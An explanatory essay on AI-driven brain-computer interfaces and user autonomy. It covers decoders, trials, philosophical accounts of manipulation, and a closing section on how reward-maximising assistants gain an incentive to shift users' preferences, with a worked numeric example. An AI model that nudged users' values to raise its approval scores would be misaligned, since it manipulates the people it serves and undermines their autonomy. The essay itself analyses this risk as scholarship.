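# Manipulation and loss of autonomy when AI works through neural interfaces

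## How AI comes between a brain and the world

A neural interface records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a neural interface that links the brain to a computer. Nearly everyone with an implanted BCI has paralysis or has lost intelligible speech because of a spinal cord injury, a stroke, or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Their brains still produce the activity that would normally move a hand or a tongue, and the device uses that activity to move a cursor or robotic arm, or to produce a synthetic voice.

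Decoders, the programs that convert recorded brain signals into commands or words, increasingly use AI. The signals are noisy and incomplete, so designers let decoders use other helpful information, such as which word tends to come next. Some of the output then comes from the machine. Ethicists worry that this help could steer or narrow a person's choices while the person still feels in control.

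Any assessment of how AI threatens users' autonomy has to start with what neural interfaces give back to them. In UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, William Muirhead, the neurosurgeon who leads the British trial of Neuralink's implant, calls the ability to navigate technology a vital aspect of personal agency. He is not neutral, since he runs the trial, but one user's experience supports his view. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written by a researcher and a user named Casey, describes how Casey has used a speech and cursor BCI independently at home for nearly two years. Someone who cannot speak intelligibly would not gain unassisted speech by giving up AI assistance.

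### Reading, stimulating and closing the loop

Recording implants differ mostly in how close they get to the brain's cells. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) sorts them by position: some penetrate the cortex (the brain's outer layer), some lie on its surface, and some sit inside the brain's veins. Neuralink's N1 penetrates the cortex with 128 threads that carry eight electrodes each, according to UCLH (2025), the London hospital trust that hosts the trial. That gives it 1,024 recording points. Synchron, a New York company, slides its device into a blood vessel at the motor cortex, the region that controls the muscles. This avoids brain surgery but captures less detail. Synchron's users pick on-screen options by imagining that they move a foot (Scientific American, *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, 2025).

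Wearables are even farther from the neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes at the scalp produced by the averaged firing of huge populations of neurons, and anyone can buy a headband or headphones with EEG sensors. Meta's wristband often comes up in the same discussions, but Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that it records the electrical activity of forearm muscles rather than the brain. By the time a signal reaches the forearm, the wearer has already begun to send it, so the wristband has less room than an implant to act before its user does.

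Stimulation works in the other direction, with the device delivering current, or sometimes sound, to change what the person perceives, feels or can do. Some stimulators treat disease and others supply a sense. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp is now allowed to sell an implant of the second kind in Europe. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient with a single implant from Cortec that both supports the recovery of his movement and lets him control a computer. Cortec's chief executive believes this is the first such case.

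A stimulator that runs on fixed settings is an open loop. In a closed loop, the device measures the nervous system, acts on the person, measures the result and adjusts. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is working towards a closed-loop system for psychiatric illness that would track the neural signs of a symptom, stimulate the brain and record its response. Simpler closed-loop devices are already on sale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues name two sleep headbands, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind, that monitor EEG in real time and play sounds meant to alter brain activity.

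A cursor BCI also has a feedback loop, but the user makes the corrections, pulling the cursor back when they see it drift. A closed-loop device makes the corrections itself, towards a target that somebody else may have set.

### One signal, from electrode to loudspeaker

The first participant in a trial of the Connexus implant, from the Texas company Paradromics, is a 68-year-old Michigan woman whose speech is very hard to understand because of a motor neuron disease. News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants* gives enough detail to trace how a single sound gets from her brain to the outside world.

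When a woman with a brain implant tries to say a "p", more than 400 electrodes in the region of her brain that handles speaking pick up the related activity. A wire under the skin carries the signals to a transceiver in her chest, which sends them on to a receiver and a computer. Software then treats some of the data as signal and discards the rest. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, says that deep learning keeps finding usable information in what his team had taken for noise. Changing how the software processes the data can substantially improve a user's control of a cursor, though only the improvement is visible on the screen. In the weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had surgery, some of his implant's threads retracted, which left fewer working electrodes. The company then changed how its software processed the signals and reported that his performance improved,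 according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026).

Next the decoder labels the pattern as a "p". It learned to do this from recordings of people attempting sounds or movements that the researchers already knew. The learning continues after that, and Lee Marten, a former Vancouver police sergeant with a Neuralink implant, still does "brain training" exercises every week, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*.

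Vikash Gilja, chief scientific officer at Paradromics, says that the recordings let researchers tell attempted speech from imagined speech and from listening. At this step, therefore, a person or a trained threshold has to determine which of these the computer will say aloud. A loose threshold risks voicing words that the woman only thought, while a strict one makes her work hard for every syllable.

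Decoders also make many mistakes, which is the practical reason for adding more AI. Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* (2026) describes two people who typed through 30 finger movements, each tied to keys on a virtual keyboard. One, who has ALS, reached 110 characters a minute at 95 percent accuracy. The other reached 47 characters a minute at 81 percent. Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively* reports that Edward Chang's group in San Francisco decoded attempted words and gestures at the same time with roughly two-thirds accuracy, even with only about ten words and phrases and a similar number of gestures.

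The software builds words from sounds and then sentences from words, and at this stage it begins to infer the speaker's goal. Matthew Willsey, who placed the Michigan woman's implant, compares the process to dictating a message to a phone. Dictation software typically chooses each word by how well it fits the sound and how probable it is in context. Suppose the electrode signals don't show whether she tried to say "pill" or "bill". After "I need to take my", a language model will choose "pill" and will nearly always be right. But the weaker the signal, the more the choice depends on what people in general tend to say, which most disadvantages speakers who mean something unusual.

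A system can also detect a person's goal before they attempt to act on it. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down by a car crash in 2008, later joined a trial at the California Institute of Technology. Besides the usual implant in her motor cortex, she had one in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that takes part in planning. The system trained on her brain signals while she imagined playing an on-screen piano. According to the trial's leader, Richard Andersen, it could then detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it. Smith produced melodies, but she felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves". This was not manipulation, because the software only acted early on an intention that was hers. Still, her report suggests that a person's feeling of control may not match the actual source of an act, since she felt less control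 than she had. The opposite error, feeling more control than one has, is the one that matters for manipulation, and her case is no evidence of it.

Once the software has identified a user's goal, it can complete the action. The chatbot Grok, for example, drafts replies for a Neuralink participant who cannot speak. Software could also complete much smaller actions. In unpublished work, Synchron's researchers say that they can decode an error signal that appears just before a user selects an option by mistake and slightly before the user is aware of the slip. A BCI could use this signal to correct the selection automatically, which would save time but would also mean the device was acting for the user without waiting for them. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, describes AI as a "dial" with which users trade agency for speed.

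The result then returns to the user as a moving cursor or a spoken sentence, and the user adapts to it. According to Neuralink's own account, summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), participants start by trying to move a hand. After a few minutes they no longer think about the hand, and the cursor goes where they want. Good tools feel this way, but this is plausibly also when users would find it hardest to notice if the AI replaced a small part of what they intended. Marten's app shows him his neural activity live, but he cannot tell from the raw activity which part of a movement was his. Designers decide whether an interface shows the words it rejected or marks the corrections it made.

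### Brain foundation models

Until recently, engineers trained most decoders for one task or one dataset. A brain foundation model is first trained on a large pool of mostly unlabeled recordings from many people. In a common training method, the model learns to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest, and in doing so picks up patterns that recur across brains. Engineers then adapt it to a particular job, such as detecting epilepsy or running a new user's BCI, with relatively little extra data. BrainLM learned in this way from 6,700 hours of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, and BrainWave from more than 40,000 hours of electrical recordings. NeuroLM converts EEG into tokens, the units that a language model processes, so that a single system can relate brain activity to words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who collect these examples, caution that the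 models cannot read arbitrary thoughts and that any in-depth decoding needs the person's cooperation and hours of training. When a user's own signal provides too little information, the model's guess relies partly on patterns it learned from other people.

### Who has these devices in December 2026

Roughly two hundred people have, or have had, an implanted BCI. Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives fewer than 200 worldwide. In 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, estimated in November that China alone had about 120, counting only people who had carried an implant for over a month and still had it. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because adding Neuralink's participants and two decades of academic volunteers to the Chinese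 total could bring it above 200. The Financial Times may also count differently, since its example of a recipient is a man who had his device for a few days. Percentages drawn from a group this small and unevenly counted deserve caution.

By its own count, Neuralink had 21 participants in late January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November. That day it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study meant to supply the main evidence for an application to sell a device. The trial is open to people with ALS, according to the announcement quoted in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). It will test whether they can control digital devices by thought, with a focus on independence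 in daily life, and whether the system stays safe and reliable over the long term. Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol.

Permission to run the trial does not allow Neuralink to sell the implant. Unwire.hk reports that participants should expect to commit about 24 months. FDA review of a new brain implant may then take another 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for the full two years of data before it applies, it is unlikely to sell the implant in the United States before the end of 2029.

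Speech implants are at an earlier stage. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE*, a copy of a registry entry, lists a Neuralink study with places for six people with severe speech impairment. According to Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, the FDA gave the company permission in November 2025 to test its device, and the company will follow its first participant for six years.

China has moved faster to market. In March 2026 its regulator cleared NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for sale to adults with certain spinal cord injuries in the neck. Electrodes above the brain's outer membrane record signals of the intent to grasp, and a decoder uses them to drive an air-powered glove (ECNS, *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device*, 2026). The first commercial patient received the implant that summer (China Daily, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026), and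 by November doctors had written 12 prescriptions. In trials, users could operate the system at home about a month after surgery (Qazinform, *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*). As the device spreads, more of its use will take place away from researchers.

Consumer devices reach far more people but detect far less. Many thousands of enthusiasts use neurotechnology headsets, though there are no reliable figures. EEG can register broad states such as alertness, tiredness or anxiety, and companies sell software that turns these into live scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call such scores rough estimates that muscle movement and outside noise easily disrupt. The skull weakens the signals so much that scalp devices cannot yet reliably turn thoughts into computer commands, let alone recover a sentence that someone is silently thinking. Yet EEG can pick up small voltage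 changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. The neuroethicist Marcello Ienca, of the Technical University of Munich, says that these changes could reveal how the person's attention and decisions relate to what they perceived. Even a noisy reading of what catches a wearer's attention might be more useful to someone trying to influence them than a poor transcript of their thoughts.

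### What the evidence has to answer

Oxley predicts that BCIs which combine neural data with a person's other digital data will one day respond to wants the person may not be aware of, in ways that might nudge their thinking and behaviour. Shanechi doubts it, because a device can decode only what its training data allow, and such data are hard to get. Even if such a system were possible, it would harm users only if a company built it to serve some end other than theirs, or trained it towards a measure that drifted away from what they value. Users might object if they noticed, but Angle wonders whether people who hand over some control will find the resulting action alien, or "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place".

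## What it means to be autonomous and to be manipulated

Angle's question about people who hand over some control is partly about a feeling and partly about a fact. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action, whatever its actual cause, the sense of agency. Autonomy means governing one's choices by values and reasons that are one's own. A person can have either without the other. Nancy Smith felt that the piano keys in her trial pressed themselves, although she intended to play. If a surgeon secretly rewrote someone's values overnight, that person might still feel entirely in charge. Experimenters can measure the sense of agency, with some difficulty, but they can't determine from it whether a person is autonomous. That depends on what makes a value one's own, which philosophers have disagreed about for more than fifty years.

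### What makes a desire one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) explains free will in terms of the present structure of a person's mind. People have desires, and they also have desires about those desires. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire would not move him, so when he takes the drug he acts on a will he does not want. A "wanton" addict has no view about which desire should move him. As Pomona College's notes on the paper explain, neither has free will in Frankfurt's sense, which requires a person's will to conform to their second-order volitions. Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who would take the drug whatever he thought about it but is glad to do so. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation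 and Blame*, points out that we may still blame this man, even though he lacks freedom of the will, because he has made the desire his own by endorsing it.

Suppose a brain stimulator gave its user a craving to gamble. If she hated the craving, she would be like the unwilling addict and could tell her doctor. If the stimulation also made her approve of the craving, she would meet Frankfurt's conditions and have nothing to report. This illustrates what Cyr describes as a popular objection to accounts like Frankfurt's, that a brainwashed person can have exactly the psychological structure they require. The account also faces a regress. If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it, something has to make the endorsement mine, and a further endorsement would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, but this has not satisfied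 his critics.

John Christman, one of those critics, thought that the history of a desire matters too. In *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, Quante (2012) regards this addition as Christman's crucial advance on Frankfurt. Under Christman's conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

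To apply Christman's test to an implant, we would show the user a full log of how stimulation shaped her new taste and ask whether she objects. Her answer can mislead because she may object to the process but still endorse the taste, as a pianist may love to play but hate how her teacher made her learn. A worse problem is that the device may have changed the values she uses to judge the log. If it did so but left her ability to reflect intact, it is unclear whether that counts as inhibiting self-reflection.

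The best-known thought experiment supporting the historical view comes from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's priorities with a copy of Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it and endorses it. On Frankfurt's account, the two women are equally autonomous. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, and that the difference lies entirely in how each woman acquired her values.

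Relational accounts of autonomy focus on a person's dealings with others. On moderate versions, people need certain relationships to develop and keep the skills of self-government. Marina Oshana defends a stronger claim, that autonomy partly consists in not being under someone else's power. On her view, a person who contentedly lives under another's control lacks autonomy even if she chose that life and would choose it again. An implant user whose manufacturer can change the decoder remotely would therefore have some cause for concern, even if the company never abused that power. But restoring speech through a BCI also matters greatly on this view, because a person whom nobody can understand depends on others to guess what she wants.

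Baumann (2008) suggests judging any theory of autonomy by whether it describes a condition worth having and serves the purposes for which morals, politics and law need the concept. Strong relational accounts have trouble serving the legal purposes. A court that treated dependence as a lack of autonomy might feel entitled to overrule the decisions of people with severe paralysis, nearly all of whom depend on others.

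### Hidden influence and indifference to reasons

People can lose autonomy through illness or accident, whereas manipulation is something that one party does to another. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes Robert Kane, who distinguishes forcing people against their will from steering them while they feel that they have made up their own minds. He calls the steering "covert nonconstraining control". His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose founder has conditioned its members since childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody there coerces or punishes anyone, and the members are delighted with their desires.

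In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that to manipulate someone is to influence their decision-making in a hidden way, typically by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. A robber's threat is coercive, but the victim can see the influence, whereas a manipulated person can't see it and so can't take it into account. The definition fits neural interfaces well, because a user cannot see a decoder discard her second-choice word.

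Yet some manipulation happens in plain view. A friend who sulks until you cancel your plans may succeed even though you both know what he is doing. Michael Klenk argues from such cases that manipulation is often hidden but does not have to be. On his account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the person any reasons. The sulking friend fits this account, and so would a system that chose, from several equally true messages, the one users were least likely to question.

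Klenk's definition may be too broad. Electrical stimulation for depression does not give the patient a reason to feel better, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation when the patient has asked for it. The natural repair is to consider the decision to use the method as well as the method itself. The psychiatrist gave the patient reasons, and the patient accepted stimulation as a means of treatment. A company that later retuned the same stimulator to make her more agreeable could not justify the change in this way.

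### Three thought experiments with devices in the brain

Philosophers imagined brain implants long before engineers could build useful ones. Most of their thought experiments concern moral responsibility, meaning whether a person deserves praise or blame, which is not quite the same as autonomy. They are still the clearest tests available, because a philosopher can stipulate facts that a clinician would have to guess.

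*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, a man named Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide the wrong way, Black will step in, perhaps by manipulating "the minute processes" of Jones's brain. Black could predict the decision without reading Jones's thoughts if Jones's face had always twitched before one choice and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concludes that he is fully responsible because Black's presence played no part in what Jones did.

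Some critics of the case say that Jones keeps a small alternative, because he could have shown the sign that triggers Black. Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, gives Frankfurt's answer that this alternative is at most the precursor of a decision and too slight to ground responsibility. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that nothing could force Jones to perform an unavoidable action, given what it is for someone to act. If she is right, whatever Black produced by intervening would not be Jones's action.

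A BCI that used Synchron's error signal to correct its user's selections would be a well-meaning version of Black, the figure in Frankfurt's thought experiment who intervenes only if a person is about to choose something he doesn't want. Whenever the device did not intervene, the selection would be entirely the user's. But Frankfurt's conclusion about a single act doesn't extend to a year of selections, because over that year the device would have overridden every choice it classed as a mistake, including any it classed wrongly.

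In Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment with a radio-like technology. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and in the third, a strict upbringing taught him to reason that way. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events fully determine later ones. In every case he endorses his desire to kill her and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to his responsibility. He concludes that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame.

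McKenna sorts the replies by the premise they reject. The soft-line reply is that manipulated people differ from ordinary ones in some relevant way. The hard-line reply is that there is no such difference, and that the manipulated person may still be free and responsible. McKenna recommends the hard line wherever possible, though he concedes that it goes against a strong intuition. The ethics of implants depends only partly on this dispute, because the neuroscientists have seriously wronged Plum even if he is as responsible as anyone else.

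In Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature but leaves his desires unchanged. He accepts these thoughts without checking them, though he is slightly puzzled that he has them so often. Lehrer argued that Truetemp does not know the temperature, even though his beliefs are reliably true, because he has no idea why he should trust them. The case matters for autonomy because people act on their beliefs. Truetemp puts on a coat at the right moment, but for a reason he could not defend. Telling him about the device and its track record would mostly solve this problem, since he could then treat the device like any other thermometer.

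The table applies the accounts to these cases and to Beth. The entries are interpretations, because most of these authors never discussed each other's examples.

| Case | Feels in control? | Autonomous by endorsement? | Autonomous by history? | Autonomous on a strong relational view? | Manipulated: hidden influence? | Manipulated: indifference to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, while Black stays idle | Yes | Yes, for this act | Yes | No, Black has power over him | No | No |
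| Jones, if Black alters his brain | Probably | Only if Black also changes what he endorses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beth, after the dean's brainwashing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plum, controlled by radio | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truetemp | Yes, though puzzled | Yes, if he endorses acting on the belief | Unclear | Depends on who controls the device | Yes | Yes |

Every person in the table feels in control, or probably does, so that feeling can't be used to distinguish the case where Black stays idle from the one where he intervenes. The Truetemp case also shows that someone can bypass a person's judgement while giving them only true beliefs, so a test for manipulation based only on false beliefs would miss it.

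### The reply that all values have outside causes

Nobody chooses their values from scratch. Parents, teachers and advertisers all shape what people want, so it is fair to ask why an implant should be worse. In a passage that Mele quotes, Frankfurt argues that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for what followed, because all of us are products of "circumstances over which we have no control". Frankfurt considers it irrelevant whether the causes are natural forces or another person's designs.

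Mele answers with a version of the story in which Beth is one of the gentlest people on Earth and has worked since her teens to become so. While she sleeps, psychologists leave her memory intact but replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who spent years hardening himself against pity. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon. Both killers satisfy Frankfurt's conditions. Mele holds Chuck responsible but cannot see Beth as responsible, because only Chuck had a say in acquiring those values.

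This reply does not depend on whether the universe is deterministic. Mele retells the story with a tiny chance that the brainwashing would fail, and expects readers who excused Beth to still excuse her. He also does not object to designers as such. In another of his examples, a goddess creates Ernie as a single cell, designed so that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Mele thinks that anyone who believes responsibility can survive determinism should accept that Ernie is responsible. Unlike Beth, Ernie had no earlier values to overwrite.

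Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the condition behind this judgement. Someone is not responsible for an act if their earlier values ruled out even wanting to do it, they were responsible for having those values, and recent manipulation without their consent suddenly and radically reversed them. The reversal must also leave them either unable to do otherwise or able to do otherwise only because of values the manipulators installed. Beth meets these conditions, but someone whose closed-loop device shifted their preferences slightly each week for two years would not, because the change would be neither sudden nor radical. Mele offers the conditions only as sufficient for excusing someone, so they don't settle whether that user is responsible. With neural interfaces, such gradual change is much more plausible than a sudden reversal.

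Talbert rejects the historical view. He thinks George's family could reasonably blame the altered Beth because her act expressed real ill will, wherever it came from. He may be right about blame, but one can still think that Beth lost control of her own life that night, and loss of control is what matters to someone considering an implant.

In a passage quoted by The Information Philosopher, Daniel Dennett asked how to tell good education from "dubious propaganda, and bad brainwashing". He thought manipulation excuses people only when purposeful agents have been using them for their own ends. Mele disagrees, since readers who excuse Beth would presumably also excuse her if a brain tumour had caused the change. The tumour case is relevant to AI because software could shift a person's values as an unintended side effect. That might not count as manipulation on Klenk's definition, which requires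 an aim, but on a historical account it would still reduce the person's autonomy.

A good teacher gives pupils reasons and the means to reject them, so Klenk's account separates teaching from brainwashing fairly easily. An upbringing passes Christman's test if the grown child would not have resisted it. Relational theorists can set the past aside and ask who has power over the person now. Frankfurt's account helps least here because it gives no grounds for objecting to well-executed brainwashing.

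### What a user can safely delegate to a BCI

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) applies this debate to current devices, using three levels of autonomy from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Operational autonomy is freedom to choose the means to a fixed objective, as when a driver-assistance system controls a car. Strategic autonomy is freedom to choose or rank objectives within a larger goal, as when a self-driving car picks a detour. Moral autonomy requires someone to recognise a principle as their own reason for acting, and Richter argues that no machine can do this. A user may delegate operational tasks almost completely, but strategic tasks need stronger safeguards because the user must be able to comprehend, assess, challenge or interrupt what the device is doing. The overall test is whether delegation preserves or increases the patient's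 autonomy.

This gives sensible results in several cases. A seizure implant could release a drug automatically or warn the patient and let her decide, which would give her more control but also more responsibility for her safety. Richter worries more about a closed-loop stimulator for depression. It might detect a patient's low mood at a funeral and correct it, because it tracks her neural activity but has no information about where she is or why she is sad. He would like the patient to approve each stimulation, but admits that asking her several times a day is impractical.

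Richter's treatment of communication is less convincing. He places AI-assisted spelling for people with ALS at the operational level because he says the system does not make decisions. If it did, he reasons, it would choose the letters. Current decoders often do choose. A language model that chooses "pill" over "bill" may only be finding the means to express a sentence the speaker already had in mind. When Grok drafts a whole reply for a Neuralink participant, the software also supplies part of what he says, which looks strategic by Richter's definition. The participant can still reject the draft, so the delegation may well be acceptable, but it needs the stronger safeguards.

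Richter also considers a good person whom someone has brainwashed into doing wrong. He says she is not morally autonomous but still acts intentionally and has operational and strategic autonomy, asking "Who else would act?" She would feel in control because she still plans, compares options and carries out her decision. The case also exposes a weakness in his safeguard for strategic tasks, because she can comprehend, challenge and interrupt but no longer wants to. Richter accepts that a user may be unable to tell which behaviour came from the device, and says that researchers and developers should at least be able to. Someone other than the user would then have to check a device that can alter preferences.

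### Asking to be steered

Some people would want a device they could not interrupt. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards his death, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. The ropes hold him when he hears the song and wants to go to the Sirens.

Ulysses clearly does not feel free while he is tied to the mast and hears the Sirens. On Frankfurt's account, the ropes serve his will if he still wishes, underneath, that his desire to go to them would lose, and frustrate it if he does not. The historical accounts favour the view that the ropes serve his will, because he foresaw how the song would produce the desire and took steps to resist it. Relational theorists can add that the crew act on his orders and will soon untie him. Nor has anyone manipulated him, because the crew hide nothing and act on reasons he gave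 them.

A stimulating implant complicates this, because it can change the person who gave the orders. Morente Parra, in *BCI, Personal Identity and Autonomy. Ulysses on the Ship of Theseus*, compares the user to Ulysses tied to the mast of a ship that has changed so much it is hard to recognise. If he later wants something else, it is unclear whether others should obey the earlier or the later Ulysses. She proposes adapting the "Ulysses contract" from mental health care. Before using the device, a person would specify what should trigger an intervention, which relatives or clinicians may act, what they may do (such as suspending stimulation or limiting its settings), and how to review or revoke the agreement. These trusted people could then switch the device off even if the user no longer wanted them to.

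The contract is weakest when the user would most need it. Morente Parra accepts that doctors cannot force treatment on a patient who chose it earlier and now refuses. Richter finds a similar limit in the case of a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but left him manic. Richter thinks advance instructions could help in that case because mania had taken away the man's capacity to decide. But if the only change had been to his personality, Richter thinks removing the implant against his present wishes would be too intrusive, even if he had asked for its removal beforehand. Another danger is protecting people from changes they are willing to accept. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) quotes one researcher who thought it "beyond arrogant" to deny someone a BCI because it might alter their identity.

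Ulysses gave narrow consent: he named the danger, chose the people who would hold him, and knew that the restraint would end when the ship had passed the island. A user who asked an AI to stop her from sending messages in anger would be in much the same position. One who asked it to make her happier would leave the method, the duration and even what counts as happier to the system. She would know that it was steering her but not when, and it is not clear whether such influence is hidden under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Her later satisfaction would be weak evidence that she still consented, because the system was meant to produce it. It would be better to ask her again with the steering turned off. If she speaks through the same implant, this is possible only if its designers have kept the steering separate from the speech function.

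## How an assistant's optimisation can work against a person's values

An AI system can steer a person who never asked to be steered, even if its designers didn't intend it to, when steering improves the metric they built it to maximise.

Software can't measure what a person values, so designers choose a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as approval, time of use or a brain signal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If an action changes what the user wants to something easier to provide, the program's scores rise just as they would if it had become better at helping her, so the training reinforces both kinds of action.

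A preference shift occurs when a system meant to serve a person's wants changes them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) credits research from 2022 with formalising the problem for recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. Such systems gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. "Incentive" here means only that the highest-scoring behaviour includes changing the user. Personalisation doesn't remove the incentive, because a personalised assistant typically aims to satisfy the wants it has inferred so far, including any it helped to produce.

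### Which version of the person gives the score

Most reinforcement learning assumes one fixed function that scores every outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a function that depends on the person's state of mind. At step *t*, the world is in a state $s_t$, the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, and the AI takes an action $a_t$. The person's cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. The action influences the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. The reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score that someone in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to that step.

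A person whose cognitive state changes along the way may score the same step differently at different times. Before anyone can call a policy (a rule for choosing actions) the best one, they have to decide which scores to add up. Over *H* steps, they could use the person's initial preferences throughout, the preferences the person has at each step, or the preferences the person ends up with:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

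$$U_{\text{current}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

A person's initial, current and final preferences can favour opposite policies. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores such content at −100 and converted Bob scores it at +100. If Bob starts out ordinary, his initial preferences favour never showing it to him. His current preferences at each step favour converting him whenever there are more than two steps, since the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. His final preferences favour converting him even if there is only one step, because by the time he evaluates it he is a conspiracy theorist and approves.

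Optimising for a person's initial preferences also causes problems, even though it seems safe. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. The paper also uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI optimising for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

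The mathematics can't determine which preferences ought to count. If the example used physiotherapy that Bob dreads at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers would be the same, but the assistant would be acting as a good therapist does.

### An invented example over ten periods

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman with a speech implant likes to phrase things her own way, and an AI assistant suggests replies for her to accept or reject. When the assistant tries to match her phrasing, she gives it 5 approval points a period. It could instead spend one period pushing stock phrases, which it completes more reliably. That period earns only 2 points, but by the end she has grown used to stock phrases and gives 8 points in every later period.

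Over ten periods, matching her phrasing earns 10 × 5 = 50 points, while nudging her earns 2 + 9 × 8 = 74, so a system that maximises current approval will nudge. By her original values, though, each later period of stock phrases is worth only 1 point, so the nudging plan is worth 2 + 9 × 1 = 11. Her final preferences would favour nudging, because she now rates the nine later periods at 72 in total. The plan would fall short of 50 only if she rated the period of nudging below −22. The company's chart of her approval would show a brief dip followed by a lasting improvement.

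Which plan scores higher depends on the horizon, meaning the number of periods over which the system adds up its reward. Over two periods the plans tie at 10 points. Over three or more, nudging wins, and its lead grows by 3 points with each additional period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified world in which one action can irreversibly move a person from one cognitive state to another. If the long-run average approval available after the change exceeds the best average available without it, a system that maximises current approval will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

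Shortening the horizon can create a different problem. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gets immediate engagement but erodes the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

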